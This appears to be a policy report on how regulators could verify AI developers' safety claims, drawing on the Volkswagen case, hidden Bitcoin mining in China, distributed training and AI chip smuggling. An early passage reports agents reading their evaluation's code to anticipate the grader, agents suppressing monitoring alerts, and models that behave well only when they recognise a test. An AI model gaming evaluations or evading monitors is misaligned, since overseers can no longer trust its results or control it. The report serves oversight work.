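Suppose that Larkfield's published safety plan promises extra protection for any model that can complete half of a certain set of hacking tasks. Its new model has a 15% chance of success each time it attempts a task. If the testers allow one attempt per task, the model completes about 15% of them. If they allow ten, and the attempts are independent, the share it completes at least once is

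1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

Larkfield reports 15% without giving the number of attempts. The figure is accurate, but a real attacker can try as often as they like. An engineer might have chosen a single attempt to save money, so the regulator would again need an internal message to prove intent to mislead. SB 53 would make the report unlawful only if it were a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

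Volkswagen had sold the cars it lied about, so a small team of West Virginia researchers could drive them for weeks without asking permission. Larkfield's critics would lack that access before release, when the model exists only on computers that Larkfield controls. After release, outsiders can test the model, but the public version may refuse hacking requests that the internal version would carry out. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only and ran with reduced safeguards, so outsiders would have learned little about it from testing ChatGPT.

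Unlike Volkswagen's regulators, AI regulators face a product that can learn to reason about how people are testing it. A car recognises a test only if an engineer has programmed it to. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents read the published paper and code for their evaluation and worked out what they thought the grader would check. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its developer might report false results in good faith, and there would be no message telling staff not to get caught.

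### What evaluators inside the company could change

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders inspect the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised to match this. The White House Accord adds outside auditors at six companies. OpenAI had also let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their own report, but that investigation began after the attack and required OpenAI's consent.

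An evaluator with access to Larkfield's model could run each hacking task ten times and get 80%. He could also test models that the company never intends to release and ask engineers why they had allowed only one attempt. The California board accepted Audi's answer in a day because it had no measurements of its own for that engine. The evaluator would not have to take the company's word in the same way.

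The evaluator would still depend on the company to tell him which models exist, and the records are too large for anyone to read. If 80 incidents each appeared in a single run among 2 billion, an evaluator who read a million runs chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one. Some incidents involved hundreds of agents, which improves the odds. He would have to search with automated monitors, and if the developer built and ran them, he would share its blind spots. OpenAI's own staff, with full access to their systems, missed the meaning of what they saw in May.

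Embedded evaluators would therefore make deliberate misreporting much harder, because the company would have to deceive people who can run their own tests. They would help less with finding incidents the developer has overlooked, unless they brought their own tools and had time to look for things nobody had asked about.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, not a regulator, so a board that disliked a finding could keep it from the government. Volkswagen's plea agreement set stricter terms for the independent monitor who was to oversee the company for up to three years. Volkswagen proposed the candidates, but the Justice Department chose among them and could reject them all. Volkswagen also had to promise not to employ the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years after the monitoring ended. An auditor who hopes for another contract from Larkfield has a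 reason to accept that one attempt per task was enough.

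## Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban: hiding computers from one's own state

Chinese Bitcoin miners have had to hide their machines, whereas Volkswagen had to hide only the software in its cars. China's central government banned mining in 2021, but by January 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was taking place in China again, and in mid-2026 the country still ranked third.

Bitcoin miners use computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. The first to find an answer adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Like AI training, this takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a large mine leaves many of the same physical traces as an AI data centre. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* describes a visit, before the ban, to a mine in Inner Mongolia whose roughly 21,000 computers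 supplied about 4% of the Bitcoin network's computing power.

Analysts measure that power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses.

### The fall and return of China's share

The government began its crackdown in May 2021, and CNBC reports that most of the industry went offline almost overnight. Caixin Global (2021) described how a miner called Ye, who had mortgaged his apartment to enter the business, switched off a site in Sichuan province with 2,000 large fans. In September, ten central bodies, including the People's Bank of China, issued a notice on virtual currencies. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026) describes this notice as China's main set of rules on virtual currencies until 2026.

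China had led the world in Bitcoin mining, but its share, as measured by the University of Cambridge, fell to zero in July and August 2021, Forkast reported. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows it rising to 22.29% in September, the month of the blanket ban, and standing at 21.11% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

The Cambridge series ends there, but Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the American mining company Luxor, has published more recent estimates. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% in late 2025, and Philpot (2026), in an update of the same title, put it at 12.2% in summer 2026.

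| Period | China's share of world mining | China's computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | About 40 EH/s (calculated from the shares) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
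| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | Philpot |
| Summer 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

The drop from 21% to 14% may be partly due to the two services' different methods. Still, China's computing power seems to have more than tripled under the ban. Its share fell because mining grew even faster elsewhere. The number of machines in China may not have tripled, since newer machines make more guesses.

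Modern mining machines use 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses and old ones use 25 or more, according to Philpot. At 14 to 25 joules, this hidden industry's 115 EH/s takes between 1.6 and 2.9 GW. That is more power than the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of uses, and enough to run well over a million H100s.

### How Cambridge measured the share

A lone miner might wait years for a reward, so most join pools, which combine their members' guesses and divide the income. A pool can see the internet address each miner's machines connect from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools sort these addresses by country and send the researchers only the totals. The researchers assume that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way. In the autumn of 2021 the sample covered about 38% of world mining and came mainly from pools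 once headquartered in China.

A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country, and some evidently do. In January 2022, Germany appeared in the data to have 3.06% of world mining and Ireland 1.97%, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

However, analysts calculate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, not from their addresses, so a mine behind a foreign server still counts. That total fell from a monthly average of about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 57 EH/s on 27 June. A single day's figure is unreliable because solving the puzzles is partly luck, but a drop this large means that many machines actually switched off.

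The return looks much less real. The Cambridge figures imply that the world total rose by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while the amount in China rose from almost nothing to 30 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere switched off that month, nearly half of the machines that "returned" must already have been running in August under another country's name. Miners probably could not have shipped them back to China so quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also considers such a sudden comeback unlikely, since finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes time. Its preferred explanation is that many miners never stopped. They hid behind foreign servers during the summer and went back to Chinese ones once they felt safer, because a correct answer that arrives late over a slow connection may earn nothing.

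So the figure of zero was probably wrong, and the government's initial success was smaller than it looked. The 21% may be a little wrong too, since some miners in China were presumably still using foreign servers, but it is hard to say in which direction.

Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) combines pool data with evidence on machine sales and the software that miners install. This makes it harder for miners to distort its estimates by connecting through a foreign server. But Luxor, which runs Hashrate Index, sells machines and software to miners, and sellers who deal with an illegal industry may not report everything they know.

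### Cheap power and local interests

In the rainy season, a hydroelectric dam in a remote valley can produce more power than the local lines can carry. The operator earns nothing from water that bypasses the turbines, so it gains by selling power to a nearby miner at almost any price. Cheap hydropower had made Sichuan China's second-largest mining region before the ban. According to Caixin Global, Ye got his start there in 2019 through a well-connected businessman who had just agreed with a state-owned hydropower plant to build a mine in Heishui county. The ban meant that the plant would lose the mine as a customer.

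The largest region was Xinjiang in the far west, which has abundant energy and covers about a sixth of China's land area. Mining seems to have revived there. *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) reports that people in the hardware trade described large shipments of machines to the region throughout the year, but TheEnergyMag could not confirm where the machines went.

After the ban, miners spread out over many small sites and bought power that did not pass through the public grid, which kept them out of the grid companies' records. They still had to buy the electricity from someone, and since state-owned companies run much of China's power industry, part of the state probably knew about many of the mines that the central government was trying to close.

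There is direct evidence that state bodies and their employees took part. CNBC reports that in one case the authorities punished nearly 50 people over mining, 21 of whom worked for state-owned companies or Communist Party agencies. In Jiangsu province, the communications regulator found that 21% of the internet addresses involved in mining belonged to state-owned institutions. Some of these addresses may reflect only employees running a few machines on their employer's electricity, and the count doesn't show how much computing power each address had.

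The figures show that people inside the state were mining, and the dam contract shows why a local enterprise might want miners nearby, but none of this proves that officials protected the mines in return for money. Lack of capacity could also plausibly explain some of the failure to enforce the ban, because a county in Xinjiang may have few inspectors to cover a large area of desert. But it doesn't explain mining inside state institutions in Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces.

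### The Xinjiang inspections of December 2025

Rumours of raids in Xinjiang circulated on social media during 2025, including claims that authorities had seized hundreds of thousands of machines. On 13 December Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, wrote that mining in the region was under renewed scrutiny. Two days later he estimated that at least 400,000 machines had stopped and that global hashrate had fallen by about 100 EH/s in a day. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that several industry sources confirmed the shutdown.

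If Kong was right, inspectors had closed more than two-thirds of the mining that Hashrate Index had attributed to China. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against the pools' own figures. Hashrate fell most at two pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led power companies to cut supplies. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s combined, but they also serve miners abroad, and most recovered within days. Only SpiderPool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s.

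Philpot later estimated that the inspections had taken about 13% of China's capacity offline, or roughly 19 EH/s. This is close to the SpiderPool figure, although both estimates rely partly on pool data. He also concluded that operators had mostly moved rather than given up. TheEnergyMag suggests that some miners may have switched off while the inspectors were in the area and restarted after they left. If so, the recovery would be poor evidence of how many sites the inspectors had visited. Litecoin, another currency mined in much the same way, lost about 20% of its computing power and had not recovered several days later, so the inspections may have done more damage to Litecoin mining.

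It is harder to judge how long the effect on Bitcoin lasted, because the price of a bitcoin had roughly halved since October, which made old machines unprofitable everywhere. Philpot attributes China's decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But between spring and summer 2026, China lost about 4% of its computing power while the world lost 6%, so the lower price seems a more likely cause. Over a full year, China's computing power fell by 8% while that of the United States grew by 7%, so enforcement has probably had some effect.

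Jiangsu's regulator found miners by tracing their internet addresses, which works only on miners who don't disguise them. TheEnergyMag suspects that operators in Xinjiang gave themselves away by boasting about their mines on Chinese social media. The authorities had apparently tolerated mining in remote areas as long as the operators kept quiet. If so, they already knew about some of the mines, and only their willingness to act changed. Similarly, the state regulator in Southaven knew about xAI's turbines and let them run.

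In February 2026 eight central bodies replaced the 2021 notice with one that repeats most of it, including orders to find and close existing mines and to prevent new ones. Fakti's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* reports that the new notice makes regional authorities responsible if mining resumes. This suggests that Beijing was unhappy with how they had enforced the ban.

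### Why a training run is harder to scatter

Each mining machine makes its guesses independently of the others and exchanges only short messages with its pool, so an owner can put 500 machines beside a dam and another 500 in a warehouse several provinces away and lose only convenience. If inspectors close the warehouse, the machines at the dam keep running.

The chips in a training run all work on a single model. At each step, every chip adjusts the model slightly based on the data it has processed, and the chips must combine their adjustments before continuing. Developers therefore put them in one place and connect them with links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. The need for fast links is a large part of why frontier training happens in buildings that satellites can see.

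Researchers have been trying to loosen this requirement. In distributed training, computers at several sites each train a separate copy of the model for a while, then average their results over the internet. The sites exchange far less data, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how far a determined company could take this. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development. The imagined regulator is much tougher than any that exists. It requires all but very small groups of chips to be registered, monitors power use, heat and internet traffic, and inspects suspicious sites.

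He concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while using only hardware that nobody would have to register. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at California's 10^26. He says companies have no reason to pay this now, but might if regulation became a serious obstacle.

Those two prices also show how quickly the method becomes impractical, since ten times the compute costs more than 120 times as much. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would waste so much work that its model would be only as good as one trained in the ordinary way with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. He describes this measure as too pessimistic in milder cases, but his claim that such models could match the current frontier still seems too strong.

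The largest published run of this kind, which produced a model called Covenant-72B, is also far smaller than the ones Rahman simulates. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the figure for Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, also puts it at 0.1% of frontier scale and points out that even this run used specialised AI chips. Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had predicted, but Rahman fitted the most important parts of his model to experiments with no more than 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. He considers the general conclusion sound but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

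Time also limits the evader. Rahman assumes a training run can last two years because a treaty has slowed the whole field. At the present pace of progress, he estimates that the longest sensible run is about four and a half months, since slow runs soon become obsolete. He thinks a six-month run would still exceed the legal thresholds but produce a weaker model.

### Finding a distributed run

Rahman doubts that technical surveillance of the internet would help, because the traffic is encrypted and too small to stand out. He recommends four other measures and judges how well each would work, but nobody has tested his judgements.

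| Measure | How it would help | Against a company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips with location checks | Shows where chips are and which have gone silent | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Gives staff a reason to report | High | Low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Makes a hidden run need more sites and money | Medium | Medium |
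| Inspections at short notice | Finds evidence at one site that leads to others | Medium | Medium |

The location check would time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server whose position is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server. Most chips already in use can't reply this way, so they would go unchecked until they wore out.

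He also suggests ordinary financial investigation. A private company that spends billions of dollars on chips leaves records of invoices, loans and bank transfers, and auditors could look for large purchases without a matching data centre. Distributed training needs more hardware than ordinary training for the same result, so it is easier to detect this way.

Whistleblowers matter for a similar reason, because every site needs people to install and repair its machines. But Chinese miners kept operating despite the same weakness. People who sold and shipped their machines talked to journalists about the trade for most of 2025, months before the December inspections. An employee who reports a hidden training run achieves little if the official who receives the report already knows about it, or if the official's county earns money from the site.

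China's central government has far more control over companies and local officials than an American or European regulator could expect, but it hasn't suppressed a bitcoin mining industry that uses more than a gigawatt of power. The most likely reason is that the people closest to the mines gained from them or had little reason to look. A national AI regulator that relied on local offices to find unregistered chips could have the same problem, particularly in places that had competed to attract data centres.

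Hidden AI training would be harder for a state to detect than hidden Bitcoin mining in one respect. Anyone can calculate the Bitcoin network's total computing power, which is how outsiders knew that the machines were still running somewhere. AI training has no comparable public measure, and a developer that doesn't release its model may leave no public sign that it trained one.

But the miners survived by spreading out across small sites, and a frontier developer can't yet spread out a training run that way without getting a much weaker model. To train at the scale of Grok 4, Larkfield still needs a very large, synchronized cluster, and the small mines of Sichuan and Xinjiang are no evidence that it could hide one.

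## AI chips smuggled to China: what trade data and informants reveal

Unlike the bitcoin miners, a Chinese developer that wants a very large cluster has trouble buying the hardware, because the best AI chips come from American companies and the United States restricts their sale to China. The Commerce Department has required a licence for advanced chips since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules also cover resale through third countries, and they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. In April 2025 the department extended the requirement to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. Throughout, a Chinese company could generally still rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed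 Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that new rules announced in November 2026 aim to limit such rentals and require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Smugglers evade the controls mainly by diversion, which means redirecting chips from their declared buyer or location to an undeclared one. At the start of the route, the American government is a domestic regulator and can demand Nvidia's sales records and prosecute an executive in California. It needs the local government's help to enter a warehouse in Southeast Asia, and it has no power over a buyer in Shenzhen.

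### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers, the computers that hold the chips. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations.

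Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. False documents led Supermicro's compliance staff to believe that Company-1 was the real user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

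The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but it gives no figure for shipments there at other times. It also alleges that Company-1 sent on "most of the servers" it had ordered at the defendants' direction.

Company-1 then had to account for machines it no longer had. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas for inspection, including at a rented warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker preparing some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial number stickers. The replicas might have passed an inspection that only counted boxes and compared serial numbers, but turning on a single machine would have revealed that it was fake.

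According to the indictment, Company-1 had nowhere to store or use all the servers it ordered, so anyone who compared its orders with its data centres could have become suspicious without inspecting the servers.

The Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives no date for the hold. The charges came about ten months after the $510 million of shipments and three months after the December inspection. Investigators probably had good reason to stay quiet while they gathered evidence, but an outsider counting smuggled chips during that time would have missed the largest known case, and there may be similar undisclosed cases now.

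Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against the others or settle how many servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. In August it announced that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme, UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports.

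### Megaspeed's imports and the chips on its sites

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, rests on a difference between two chip counts. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, which repeats findings from a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the company's sites.

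The missing 50,000 chips may have gone to China. Some could instead have been in transit or waiting for a building to be finished, and customs records might count a chip twice if it moved between the two countries. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 went to China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. On 12 November 2026, the company said it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that Megaspeed did not disclose how many it owns. Malaysia's government is investigating whether any of the hardware left the country, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that it had.

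The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June, the same month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but no charges against Megaspeed are publicly known.

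The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason as a "significant risk" of diversion, which is weaker than a finding that diversion had occurred. The department listed six other companies for the same reason. One of them belongs to Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

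This was 17 months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings. The bureau that enforces the controls has reportedly had too few staff, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). That could explain part of the delay, but not all of it, because a blacklist entry takes less work than a criminal case.

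### Tips, plea deals and talkative sellers

A change in trade statistics can attract attention without showing what caused it. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Some of these chips may have gone on to China, but Malaysia also has large data centres.

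Informants can provide information that trade statistics lack. In Singapore, an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia led to a fraud case against the Aperia group of companies, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. But the tip did not reveal the whole route. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination, according to Fortune (2025). American officials were also investigating whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore.

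Prosecutors can do better when a defendant cooperates or leaves good records. Hao Global told the computer maker Lenovo that its chips were for an American customer. The Wire China traces one order from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. The real buyer was a Shenzhen company that the court documents do not name. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in a separate Florida case said a fake property company had helped ship 400 older A100 chips to China, and that law enforcement had stopped two further attempts.

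Sellers inside China have been open about the trade. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number a month later, and one seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate how much computing capacity smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from chips on sale in China, then combined them.

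The first estimate starts with a list of known allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026, before Sun's guilty plea.

It then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and it reduces the total by roughly a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Taking the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed gives:

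(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The 30,000 is for all the smaller cases. This is a rough estimate of the known diversion that really took place, but some smuggling escapes both police and journalists. Epoch AI therefore divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that become known. Its median for this rate is about 25%, and the total depends heavily on it:

| Assumed detection rate | Chips smuggled to China |
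|---|---|
| 10% | About 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | About 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | About 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random value for each input from that input's range and calculates the result. The results have a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple calculation above comes close to both ends of that interval, so the detection rate seems to explain most of the uncertainty.

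Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on studies that suggest detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The Supermicro case supports this, since the alleged scheme went back to 2023. But an average rate may not be very informative when two cases dominate the total. A single undetected scheme as large as Supermicro's alleged one could add as many as 141,000 H100e.

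The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, based on the newspaper investigations. Each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds chips that bypass these sellers, which it thinks are probably a small minority. Its median estimate for the whole period is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

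Epoch AI gives more weight to the first estimate because it includes specific quantities from indictments. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's, and is close to the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre.

The two estimates overlap a good deal, but they are only partly independent, because five of the smaller cases appear on both lists and both methods rely on what journalists happened to find. Averaging the two narrows the interval but would not correct a shared error. A comparable estimate of 452,000 H100e from the newsletter ChinaTalk is also a weak check, because it built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose method Epoch AI also followed for the resale market.

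Even so, the total was probably at least a few hundred thousand H100e. Epoch AI's lower figure allows for false allegations, and the open market in China is hard to explain without a substantial supply. The upper figure of 1.6 million is much less certain because it depends on many chips that nobody has reported seeing.

### Following individual shipments

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual purchases and shipments instead of estimating a total. For a September 2026 study, it combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records (C4ADS, 2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

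The $13.4 million would buy about 600 H100s at the price Hao Global paid Lenovo, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s.

C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that restricted chips are often part of large orders covering many products and sellers, which makes them harder for American regulators to notice.

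The study could count only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and its procurement records cover little more than six months. It would miss a server that a smuggler described as ordinary office equipment. C4ADS therefore says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Each shipment in the study still gives investigators companies and a route to follow, which Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 does not.

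### What China's government contributed

There is much better evidence that China tolerates chip smuggling than that it sponsors it by actively helping.

Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal in China. Sellers can advertise online and talk to foreign reporters with little fear that the police will close them down. By contrast, the central government banned bitcoin mining. Beijing regards the American controls as illegitimate, so it has little reason to enforce them, though it can limit chip imports when it wants to, as it did with the H20.

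The purchases by universities suggest more than official tolerance of the smuggling. C4ADS says that most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. According to C4ADS, its earlier investigation with the New York Times also found buyers that the United States had blacklisted for supporting China's military. But a university that buys a smuggled chip has not necessarily helped to smuggle it, and a government running a secret programme would be unlikely to publish the contracts.

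The most serious claim of state involvement concerns Megaspeed's former chief executive. MeriTalk, citing CNN, reports that American officials disagree about evidence that Chinese intelligence recruited her, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026), China dismisses the claims as unfounded and Reuters could not verify them. Even if true, they would not show that she moved chips on the government's behalf. No public evidence establishes that Beijing organised any of these schemes.

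Beijing's tolerance still helps the smugglers a great deal. They have to deceive suppliers, customs officers and inspectors only until the chips reach China, and American prosecutors can't compel the buyers to testify. But this tolerance also leaves the market open enough for journalists to count the sellers. If Beijing decided to hide the trade, it could order the sellers to stop advertising and keep procurement contracts secret. Epoch AI would then have almost no new evidence for its second estimate. The first would be less affected, because Commerce could still demand Nvidia's records and ask other governments for access to warehouses.

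### A total does not locate a cluster

The public cannot learn from any of these methods where the chips are running. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for the whole Supermicro case, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 would have the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. They would contain only about 16,000 physical chips, because many of the chips are faster than an H100. If one developer put them all in the same data centre and ran them at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days. But if companies bought 250 chips each, there would be about 65 buyers, none of which could train a frontier model with those chips alone.

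The trade data would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an intelligence service would need to know who received the servers and then find the buildings. American investigators may already have some addresses, since the defendants allegedly discussed delivery locations in China over encrypted messaging apps. With an address, analysts could look for cooling equipment and power lines at the site, though servers can be moved again after delivery.

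Megaspeed presents the opposite problem. Nvidia was able to count the chips at the company's sites, but the count could not show where the other 50,000 had gone. Customs records show only that they arrived in Malaysia or Indonesia. They might still be in Southeast Asia, or they might be in one Chinese data centre or many small ones. Chips that report their own location could help to answer this.

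## DeepSeek and China's data centres: what outsiders could establish

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is probably the Chinese AI developer that outsiders have studied most closely. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces it to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can download and test them, and nobody seriously doubts that it can train strong models. Outsiders dispute how many chips it has, what kind they are and where it keeps them.

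### Four claims about its chips

DeepSeek made the first claim in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which says that training the V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost comes to $5.576 million.

Outsiders can partly check that figure. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula from the EU section gives

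6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

To do this in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips would need to run at about 33% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for the computation needed for training and gets a similar result, about 2.5 million chip-hours. The token count in the calculation above is DeepSeek's own, so the match shows only that its account is internally consistent, though a large lie about this run seems unlikely.

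The second claim is an estimate by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, published on 31 January 2025, that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They thought about 10,000 of the chips were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. They said DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and kept them in more than one place, and they put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The article presents the chip counts as SemiAnalysis's beliefs and refers readers to the firm's model of chip supply for details.

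Later in 2025 a US House committee that investigates competition with China put the total at 60,000 or more Nvidia chips. The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent estimate. The extra 10,000 are the old A100s. The committee also said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China. But High-Flyer bought the A100s before the restrictions began, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s and H20s in China until the government tightened its rules. Of the 60,000 chips, only the 10,000 H100s would clearly have needed a licence when they were new.

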